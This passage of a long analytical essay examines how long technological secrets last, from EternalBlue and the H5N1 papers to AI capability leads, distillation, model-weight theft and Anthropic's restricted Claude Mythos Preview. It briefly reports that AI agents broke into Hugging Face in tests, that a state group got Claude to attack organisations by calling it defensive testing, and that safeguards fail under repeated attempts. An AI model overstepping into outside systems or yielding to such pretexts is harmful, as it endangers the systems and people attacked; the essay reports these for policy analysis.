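Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* blamed governments for stockpiling flaws, and compared the theft of EternalBlue to the loss of some Tomahawk missiles. Richard Ledgett, who had just retired as the NSA's deputy director, replied that disclosing every flaw would amount to "unilateral disarmament". Keith Alexander, a former director, said the agency already reported about 90% of the flaws it found. EternalBlue doesn't settle that argument, since nobody outside the agency can weigh five years of intelligence against the cancelled hospital operations. It does suggest that anyone who keeps a dangerous secret should prepare for losing it.

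### Counting the secrets that held

Famous cases make secrecy look worse than it is, because historians usually learn of a secret only after it gets out. If GCHQ had stayed silent in 1997, people would still believe that public-key cryptography began in California, and nobody would count GCHQ's earlier work as a secret. Other secrets have presumably outlived everyone who knew them. A smaller bias makes secrecy look better than it is, because an owner may not know that a secret is out. Germany went on trusting Enigma after the Allies had broken it, and nobody publicly connected the spies' early attacks with the NSA's tools until Symantec did in 2019.

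A fairer count would start with a list of secrets and follow all of them, including the ones that stayed hidden. Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* comes unusually close to this for software. A private research group gave the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, its records of 207 exploits and the flaws behind them, covering 2002 to 2016. These were "zero-day" flaws, meaning the public did not know of them when the group found them. On average they lasted 6.9 years before becoming public. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year outsiders found and disclosed 5.7% of the group's stock, though over the full 14 years the figure was 40%.

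Other researchers found that software flaws stay secret for much less time. Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* describes a study in which almost 13% of flaws in Google's Chrome browser were independently rediscovered within 60 days. The overall rediscovery rate reached 19.6% in 2016. The study's researchers estimated that rediscovery of flaws kept by the American government might account for up to a third of the zero-day flaws that attackers use in a year. The two studies asked slightly different questions about different software, and a flaw is likely to be found sooner in a program that thousands of experts examine.

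Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that even RAND's list shows only how often flaws became public, while critics of government secrecy mostly want to know how often a hostile agency finds the same flaw and keeps it secret. Ablon called this overlap "a big unknown". The figures do show that a secret can last for years even when many people are looking for it, and that an owner of many secrets should expect to lose some every year.

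### The bird flu papers

Biologists faced Szilard's problem again in 2011. The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each altered the virus until it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. They wanted to learn whether the wild virus might acquire the same ability and which changes to watch for.

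In December 2011, a US government biosecurity advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature*, which were considering the papers, to publish the general findings without the methods or the exact mutations. Both journals held the papers back while the debate continued. In January 2012, a group of 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this type. The pause lasted a year.

The details were withheld for only a few months. Health researchers monitoring the virus had good reason to see them, and nobody had a workable way to share them with those researchers alone. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta, and other scientists had seen the manuscripts. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication after a delay. In March, the advisory board read revised versions and changed its mind, voting for publication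 unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 on Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

Here the owners of the secret chose to release it, about six months after the board's request. Nobody is known to have used either paper to cause harm. That is only mildly reassuring, because few people have both the skill to repeat such work and the wish to start a pandemic, and one would be enough. Scarcity of materials offers much less protection than it did with the bomb, because a virus copies itself. The researchers' pause lasted longer than the secrecy, and it worked because only a few laboratories could do the experiments and most of their leaders knew one another. The same was true of Breit's physicists in 1940.

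### How far the founders were right

| Secret | How long it held | How it ended | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons per fission, 1939 | A few weeks | A rival group published | Building a bomb still took years and scarce materials |
| Carbon and plutonium results, 1940 | Long enough to keep them from Germany during the war | Theft by Soviet spies, then publication after the war | Germany's own measurement of carbon was wrong |
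| American bomb design | Four years from Hiroshima | Theft, which sped up Soviet work | Fear of retaliation |
| Bomb design, Nth Country Experiment | Three physicists needed three years | Rediscovery from open sources | Cost and scarcity of plutonium |
| Reading Enigma | The whole war, and until 1974 for the public | Publication by a former officer | The war was over |
| Public-key cryptography | Three to six years | Rediscovery | Mostly beneficial |
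| EternalBlue | More than five years | Theft | A patch, a kill switch and newer software |
| H5N1 methods | About six months | Deliberate publication | Skill, and few people with a motive |

The founders' premise holds if it means that one owner can seldom keep an important technology to itself forever. Spies, rivals and the owners themselves all ended secrets in these cases, and strong security would have prevented only some of the losses. Where others were already working on the same problem, the owner's lead usually lasted three to seven years. That range comes from a handful of famous cases, so it would be a poor forecast for anything else.

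The premise is wrong if it means that secrecy is hardly worth attempting. The physicists of 1940 kept the carbon result from Germany for as long as it mattered, and Bletchley Park kept its secret for the whole war. Both groups knew how they would use the time that secrecy gave them. GCHQ had no such plan for public-key cryptography and gained little from its lead.

Even after the Soviet Union had the bomb, the United States had good reason to keep the plans from other countries. Those countries would also have needed plutonium, so the world didn't rely on secrecy alone. The victims of the WannaCry ransomware had only a software patch to protect them, and many hadn't installed it.

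## Can AI capabilities be kept secret?

In the twentieth century, the owner of a technological secret usually kept a lead of several years over rivals working on the same problem. AI developers now measure their leads in months.

How long a lead lasts depends partly on what the developer is hiding. A company can hide that a model exists, as Britain hid that it could read Enigma messages, but few do so for long because they want customers and investors to know what they have built. A company can also hide its methods (the design, data and training procedure) or the finished model's parameters. OpenAI hid both for GPT-4.

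### Papers, staff and hints

Methods spread most easily when their inventors publish them, as Google did with the transformer. Large and small laboratories learn from each other. DeepSeek, for example, has published cheaper ways to train and run models, which any richer rival can adopt.

Staff also take methods with them when they leave. Sutskever brought what he had learned at Google to OpenAI, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, mentions researchers who moved from OpenAI to Mistral, a French company that releases open-weight models. The amount of knowledge that spreads this way is hard to measure, and higher pay draws many researchers to the leading labs instead. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000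 at DeepSeek.

A rival can also learn a lot just from hearing that something works. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect. Runners had failed for years to run a mile in under four minutes, but after Roger Bannister did it in 1954, a second man did it within seven weeks. A laboratory that knows a goal is reachable can commit fully to it without fear of wasting money. For instance, within seven months a small team of academics came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, although DeepMind had made little information public.

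### From o1 to R1

The best-known case is the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. It did not publish the training method, and it hid the models' raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025, along with the model's parameters and a paper on how it trained the model.

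That was a little over four months after o1-preview. But Epoch AI dates the full version of o1 to 17 December 2024, and by that measure OpenAI's lead was about five weeks. Several other laboratories released reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computing used for o1, though its figure for o1 is a guess.

OpenAI kept its method secret, but this gave it a lead of a few months at most. DeepSeek may have rediscovered the method, picked up hints or learned from OpenAI's models, and outsiders can't easily tell these apart. Epoch AI doubts that copying another model's answers can fully explain such an advance, because learning to reason usually takes a lot of trial and error by the model itself.

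### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is a problem for any company that sells access to a closed model, because a rival can do it without seeing the parameters. DeepSeek trained smaller models on the output of its own model, R1. One with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 97.3% for R1, and one with only 1.5 billion scored 83.9%. On harder competition problems, the smallest model scored 28.9%, while R1 scored 79.8%. A small model can learn a narrow skill this way, but it misses much of the larger model's broader ability.

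Distillation does not require very much text. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens. Google has a similar complaint. According to Fast Company Middle East, somebody allegedly sent Google's Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts to find out what makes it work so well. At 5,000 tokens per answer, that would be half a billion tokens, an eighth of Epoch AI's estimate for R1.

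Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a company reach similar abilities with several times less computing, though the evidence is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used distillation among other methods, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but Epoch AI treats that as an upper limit on the benefit. A developer can protect itself by selling its best model only to selected customers, or by not selling it at all, but then it gives up income.

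### Why a file is harder to guard than a factory

Someone who steals a model's parameters has the finished product, whereas someone who steals the design of a bomb still has to build reactors and processing plants. R1's parameters take up about 700 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Copying a model's parameters leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice.

The best-documented loss of this kind began in February 2023, when Meta offered the parameters of its LLaMA language model to approved researchers. Within about a week somebody had posted them on the forum 4chan, and Meta could not get them back. LLaMA was not closely guarded, so the leak is weak evidence of how well a company can protect a model it shares with nobody.

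The machines that answer customers need the model's parameters, so a company can't keep the parameters offline. It can, however, limit how fast data leaves those machines. Answers are tiny compared with the parameter file, so a limit can slow theft while still letting answers through. At 100 kilobytes a second, extracting 700 gigabytes would take 81 days, which gives the company time to notice. The limit helps much less against a trusted employee with physical access.

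The thief also needs expensive chips to run a large model, but can rent them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the British government's AI Security Institute, gives an idea of the price. One attempt at a long simulated cyberattack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

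### What holds imitators back

Computing power is a barrier to building powerful AI, somewhat as plutonium was for the bomb. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Even if an imitator understood a new method on the day of its release, it would need perhaps three months to train a model using that method, and the leading laboratories would keep improving their own models in the meantime.

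Imitators also lack practical know-how. Laboratories spend most of their computing budgets on experiments to find out which ideas work on a large scale. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs. If they had learned everything from hints, papers and former employees, they could have skipped most of that work.

Epoch AI concludes that smaller laboratories probably can't overcome a tenfold disadvantage in computing through ingenuity and copying. It expects American restrictions on chip exports to keep Chinese laboratories from closing much of the gap in the next two or three years. Tang Jie, who runs Z.ai, has said that the gap may be widening. But chips are a weaker barrier than plutonium was, since companies can smuggle them or rent them through the cloud. A single imitator with enough chips can also release its model's parameters to everyone.

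### How many months?

Epoch AI combines scores on many tests into a single index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. In October 2025, Epoch AI had reported an average of three months.

This rule favors open-weight models because it counts a near-tie as catching up. If the open-weight model must actually score higher than the older closed one, the average rises to six months. The score gap gives a roughly similar estimate. The best open-weight models trailed by 8 points on average, which is nearly seven months of progress at the 14 points a year by which the top score has risen since September 2024.

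The AI Security Institute tested only hacking ability. It gave models 70 short tasks and a simulated attack on a company network called "The Last Ones", which takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best models from four months earlier. On the network, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. In 2025 the institute had found gaps of six to ten months.

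The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests a wider range of skills. In May 2026, it used nine tests of hacking, programming, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. The British institute's study, published in July, put the same model five months behind on its short hacking tasks. Also in July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched an OpenAI model released six months before it in overall ability, but in hacking it matched an Anthropic model released only four months before it.

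| Who measured, and when | What they compared | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Combined index, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Combined index, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all fields | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 months |
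| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Developers can tune a model to a test whose questions are public, and Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do more of this. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. It also found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of two recent Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own unpublished programming test.

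Easy tests don't show how far apart two models are. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one set of high-school mathematics problems, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 99.5%. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%.

All these figures also measure only how old closed models were when open ones matched them, but a company deciding whether to withhold a model needs to know how long others will take to match it. That time could be quite different after a sudden advance, and the British institute warned that its result could not predict how soon open-weight models would repeat the latest jumps. The figures also exclude models that laboratories have built but not released, so the real lead is probably longer.

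### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and for a few days the United States seemed to have lost its lead in AI. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluator Arena's tests of web page design and similar work. In Arena's wider text ranking, it placed above Opus 4.8 and was 40% cheaper. Moonshot planned to release the parameters on 27 July. Until the launch, officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 counted only seven days between the launches of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, and 37 between those of Fable 5 and Kimi K3.

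A week later, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published a joint test of its hacking abilities, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 got to step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, while the best American models got to step 28.5. On ExploitBench, it never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets an intruder run any program on the target, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 was still clearly better than GLM-5.2, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

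A lead can therefore disappear in one skill but remain in another. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested distillation as a possible explanation. That would make sense, because developers who train a model on another model's answers can use only the answers they get, and American services block many requests for help with attacks.

Kimi K3 was still a more serious competitor than R1 had been. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration. They said that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, by contrast, could do many of the coding jobs that had made Anthropic rich.

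### Withholding Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to use the model for defence, and Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free usage.

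Anthropic disclosed both the model's existence and its abilities. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the company published a 244-page description, the first time it had done so for a model it was not selling. It withheld the parameters and let almost no one use the model. This was a compromise, because defenders cannot prepare for an ability they have not heard of, but rivals can learn from an announcement what to aim for.

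For many flaws that nobody had yet fixed, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash of the description. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and nobody can recover the text from the code. Once a flaw is fixed, Anthropic can publish the full description, and anyone can recompute the code to check that the company knew about the flaw in April.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had got into Mythos on the day it was announced and had used it regularly since. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that they had guessed its web address. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* traced the entry to a contractor's systems and reported that Anthropic had found no sign of damage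 to its own core systems. The intruders could use the model but did not get its parameters, so Anthropic could still shut them out. Withholding a model also does not stop it from reaching outside systems. Unreleased models did so in tests during 2026, and a July headline in Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* read "OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face".

### What defenders did with the time

The partners found flaws much faster than anyone could repair them. On 22 May, in its first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

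Open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, had more trouble. Anthropic had told them about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. The Cloud Security Alliance counted 1,596 flaws of all severities, of which 97 had been patched. Anthropic pointed out that the usual 90-day period for repairs had barely begun. But some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly, because a serious one took two weeks to fix on average. A few more months of secrecy would have helped these maintainers more than a better tool for finding flaws.

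The security expert Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move". He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details. Altman later made a broader complaint about trading away liberty for safety, apparently aimed at Anthropic's chief. The programmer Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

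Schneier may well be right about finding flaws. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI collected the public evidence and could not tell how much of the surge came from the model and how much from the money spent on searching. The developers of curl, a very thoroughly checked program, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos. The start-up AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised.

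On an index of about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure the ability to exploit flaws, however, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. Some people thought OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was just as good, partly because they compared it with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on older tests.

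### How soon others caught up

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public on 23 April, sixteen days after Anthropic's announcement. In CAISI's results, it scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on one hacking test, 70.5% to 65.6%, but much lower on ExploitBench, 40.7% to 57.2%. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones". By the summer, four closed models that anyone could use had also completed it, though the testers had switched off the safeguards that developers include in the public versions. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts.

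In June 2026, Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the restriction no longer mattered much because freely available models were so close behind. That was premature, as the best of them at the time, GLM-5.2, scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) forecast that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards. Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to join the project, including power, water and healthcare companies.

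By October GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier, around the time of the Mythos announcement at the latest. Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could work backwards from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model produced working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each.

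Anthropic has kept its most powerful hacking tools restricted, but the number of people with access keeps growing. Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, each of which includes a newer Mythos model.

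## Can many defenders contain a few attackers?

Rivals now tend to match a closed model within months, so a dangerous ability that one company develops may soon be available to anyone who can rent the computers to run it. Altman thought this would be tolerable because decent people far outnumber those who would do harm, and would use their own AIs to stop them. But outnumbering attackers helps much less when an attacker needs to succeed only once. Whether Altman was right depends on how many attacks are attempted and how reliably defenders stop them.

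### A million holders

Suppose N people hold a technology and each independently has a probability p of causing a catastrophe with it. The chance that nobody does is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If N is a million and p is one in a million, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%.

Someone with a one-in-a-million chance of doing something terrible is very trustworthy, but a large group of such people is still too dangerous. To bring the chance of at least one attack down to 1%, each person would have to be a hundred times less likely to attack, and no background check could detect that difference. If one attack inspires others, the chance of having none is higher than the formula gives, but there will be more attacks when they do happen.

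If defenders stop 99% of attempts, each holder's chance of causing a catastrophe falls a hundredfold. The table gives the chance of at least one catastrophe when each holder's chance of causing one would be one in a million without defence.

| Holders | Defenders stop nothing | Defenders stop 99% | Defenders stop 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1% | 0.01% |
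| 100 million | Almost 100% | 63% | 1% |

A hundred times as many holders therefore cancels out a hundredfold improvement in defence. Openness also adds defenders, and Altman was betting that defence would improve faster than the attempts multiplied. This can happen if, for example, each attempt has to get past many defenders who each have a separate 10% chance of catching it. Fifty defenders would miss about one attempt in 200, and a hundred would miss about one in 38,000. If the number of holders also doubled, there would be only twice as many attempts, and far fewer would succeed in total.

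Open release loses its advantage if all the defenders miss the same attacks. Suppose 5% of attacks succeed however many people defend against them. The risk is then at least about 5% with a million holders and 39% with ten million. Bostrom argued that laboratories building on the same published code may produce AIs with the same flaw, so openness may create many AIs with little variety among them.

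Bostrom also described an attack that extra defenders would do little to prevent. In his example, advances in biology make it cheap to engineer a microorganism that devastates the natural environment, but protecting against it remains impossibly expensive. Somebody will probably release it, whether by accident, for blackmail, in a war or out of a wish to end the world, and the risk grows with the number of people who can make it. Altman's good majority would have the technology too, but it would only help them make more of the organism.

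Nobody knows whether such a thing is possible. Bostrom later proposed the "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", that continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world governs itself much more tightly. Nielsen proposed a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", and thinks the evidence does not justify confidence that the vulnerable version is false. Nielsen adds that the answer depends on more than the laws of nature. For instance, whether a germ can start a pandemic depends partly on people's immune systems. Defenders may therefore be able to make the world less vulnerable if they know what to prepare for and have enough time.

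### Why publication can help both sides equally

Much of the theory about who gains from publication comes from computer security. Programmers have argued for decades about whether publishing a program's code helps the people who fix its flaws more than those who exploit them. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson proved in 2002 that, under standard assumptions, publishing the code helps both groups equally.

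Testers find the obvious flaws first. After ten minutes they may find one that causes a failure every ten minutes on average, and after half an hour they may be lucky and find one that causes a failure every 42 minutes. In a large program the luck averages out, and after *t* hours of testing the rate of failure is roughly *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on how good the code was to begin with, so ten times as much testing makes the program about ten times as reliable.

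If the owner hides the code, every flaw becomes five times harder to find, for testers as well as attackers. In the same number of hours, the testers do only a fifth as much useful testing, so the program has a failure rate of 5*K*/*t* for anyone who can see the code. An attacker who can't see it finds flaws at a fifth of that rate, which is *K*/*t* again, so the slower testing cancels out the benefit of slowing the attackers.

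The proof assumes that a program has many independent flaws, that both sides find them at random, and that somebody fixes each flaw as soon as a tester finds it. Anderson did not think these assumptions held in the real world. He wanted people to stop arguing about openness in general and look for the conditions that favour one side.

Slow repairs are one such condition. An early study of IBM's mainframe computers found that IBM fixed flaws the eighth time customers reported them. Anderson once gave a company time to repair a flaw before he published it, and its departments spent the whole period arguing about whose fault it was. Customers also have good reason to delay installing a patch that might crash an important system. When Anderson wrote, most network attacks used flaws that already had a patch.

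Motivation also matters. In the early 1990s, the British broadcaster Sky encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek*. Students in Germany could no longer watch it legally, so they worked hard to break the encryption. Hostile outsiders like these often find flaws that a company's paid evaluators miss.

Anderson's most worrying case is a program with a very large number of rare flaws. If it has a million flaws, and each would take a billion hours of testing to find on average, an attacker who needs only one of them will find one in about a thousand hours. A defender who tests for a million hours will find about a thousand flaws, but the chance that the attacker's flaw is among them is only about one in a thousand. In an earlier version, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *Why Information Security is Hard* quotes, the attacker is Paddy, an Irish Republican Army man who looks for flaws in his spare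 time, and the defender is the British Army.

Cheap AI could change this result. If defenders could afford a billion hours of automated searching, they would find 63% of the flaws, and with ten billion they would find almost all of them. Attackers with the same AI would also search faster, but there would be few flaws left for them to discover. On this calculation, defenders gain most if they can search first and on a vast scale, which is roughly the reasoning behind Project Glasswing. Defenders also need to get the flaws repaired, because attackers can still use any that nobody has fixed.

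### Minefields, patches and voices

Peter Swire, an American law professor, began with two slogans that cannot both always be right, the computer experts' "there is no security through obscurity" and the wartime "loose lips sink ships." According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, a summary of his 2004 article, Swire resolved the conflict by asking how much a disclosure helps attackers and, separately, how much it helps defenders. An army that publishes a map of its minefields tells the enemy a great deal and learns almost nothing in return. Developers who publish the code of a widely used program may tell attackers little that they could not find out anyway, and may get many useful repairs.

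Much depends on whether the attacker can try again. A hidden trap works best the first time, and works badly against someone who can easily try a thousand times and learn from each failure. Hackers can do this to a firewall or to any program sold to the public.

Swire found that supporters of open source relied on three assumptions: disclosure teaches attackers little, it leads to better defences, and those defences reach everybody who needs them. AI now makes the first and last assumptions harder to defend. GLM-5.3, for instance, could use Mozilla's own repairs to work out how to attack Firefox. Anderson had already described a similar argument by Eric Rescorla, another security researcher. Rescorla argued that if flaws are plentiful and unrelated, fixing one hardly makes a program safer, but announcing the fix makes every unpatched copy easy to attack. This is a good reason to deliver repairs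 quickly, but not a good enough reason to leave flaws unfixed.

After OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, many AI researchers borrowed arguments from computer security to defend publication. Two master's students at Brown University copied the model to show that withholding it was futile. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that wrote fake news, and released it partly so that others could learn to detect such text. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) replied that these arguments work for software because it is unusually easy to repair. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and computers can install it automatically.

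Few other weaknesses can be fixed like that. Researchers have worked for decades on an HIV vaccine and still have none. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors, and the only complete fix was to stop using master keys. A blueprint for a centrifuge that enriches uranium helps a country build a bomb without helping its neighbours defend themselves.

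Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to exploit social weaknesses more often than technical ones, because it can do things that people assume only a person can do. Criminals had already used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice by phone. They exploited the fact that people recognise one another by voice, which nobody would want to abolish. Software that detects fake voices might help, but it would have to listen to private calls, and it would sometimes flag real people. Forgers can also test their work against a detector. When the Grover team removed the fake articles that its own detector had caught, the detector did worse on the rest.

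Publication most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a discovery but could not have made it themselves. Who falls into this zone depends on what a laboratory publishes. A new scientific idea mainly helps experts, code helps people with less skill, and trained parameters help those who could not have paid for the training.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more to promote misuse than to prevent it in a significant fraction of cases. They did not weigh the other benefits of openness, such as economic growth and better science, which could easily be larger. Their contrast between software and everything else has weakened since 2020. A patch still fixes a flaw almost perfectly once it is installed, but AI can now find flaws much faster than many volunteers can fix them.

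### What 153 novices did in a laboratory

Biology is the field where a single successful attack could do the most damage, and one large experiment has measured how much AI helps beginners there. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience. The participants worked alone in four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. A random half could use the internet but not AI. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. The staff who judged the results did not know who was in which group.

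The tasks stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus participants made was harmless. The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

AI did seem to help with some of the steps. In the AI group, 69% succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have made no difference or even slightly lowered the chance of success, but it probably did not triple it.

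Between the second week and the eighth, participants with access to AI came to think it helped less, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful source. Much laboratory work involves handling things and judging by eye, which a video can show better than a written answer can.

The main result is less reassuring than it looks because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the lower rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Five people also succeeded with the internet alone, which shows that the task was within reach of a determined beginner with a laboratory.

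The experiment left out some obstacles that a real attacker would face. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate tasks, so nobody had to buy equipment, avoid attention or complete a whole project. It also left out some advantages. Models from mid-2025 often gave wrong answers about DNA sequences, which held participants back in one of the central tasks, and newer models designed for biology make fewer such mistakes. The researchers warn against treating their figures as a worst case.

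The trial also included no one from the Goldilocks zone. A person with a biology degree and a few years of practice already has the manual skill that the novices lacked, and can tell when an AI's answer is wrong. Such people are fewer than novices, but each is probably much more capable of causing a disaster. AI companies have acted without waiting for evidence about this group. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

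### Repairs and break-ins

In computer security, defenders have had successes with AI. Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in Firefox, presumably before many attackers knew of them. But many open-source projects were much slower.

Attackers are using AI as well. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence of this in real attacks, based on AI companies' analyses of how criminals and government-linked groups use their tools. In November 2025, Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had got into a few of them. The attackers had told Claude that it was carrying out defensive tests. Claude is a closed model, and so were the models behind the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

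Keeping a model closed therefore does not keep attackers from using it. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) found that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, each has only about a 7% chance, so an attacker gains a lot by being able to retry. But the company can notice a customer who keeps trying. Anthropic discovered the Chinese group's campaign and banned its accounts, which it could not have done if the group had been running a model on its own machines.

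Companies can study misuse only where they can see it, which is mostly on their own services, so these cases don't show that attackers prefer closed models. Attackers who use an open-weight model leave no records with its developer. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* notes that the 2026 review found misuse of these models harder to prevent and to trace. It is also impossible to count the attacks that defenders prevented by fixing flaws in time.

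There is therefore no reliable measure of whether attackers or defenders are ahead overall. The review's judgement, as summarised in AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is that the overall balance between attack and defence in this field "remains uncertain". The balance also varies between victims. A company like Mozilla, with paid engineers and automatic updates, can benefit within days from a better tool for finding flaws. A hospital that runs old software gets little from the same tool, as EternalBlue showed when it caused damage even though a patch was available.

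### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

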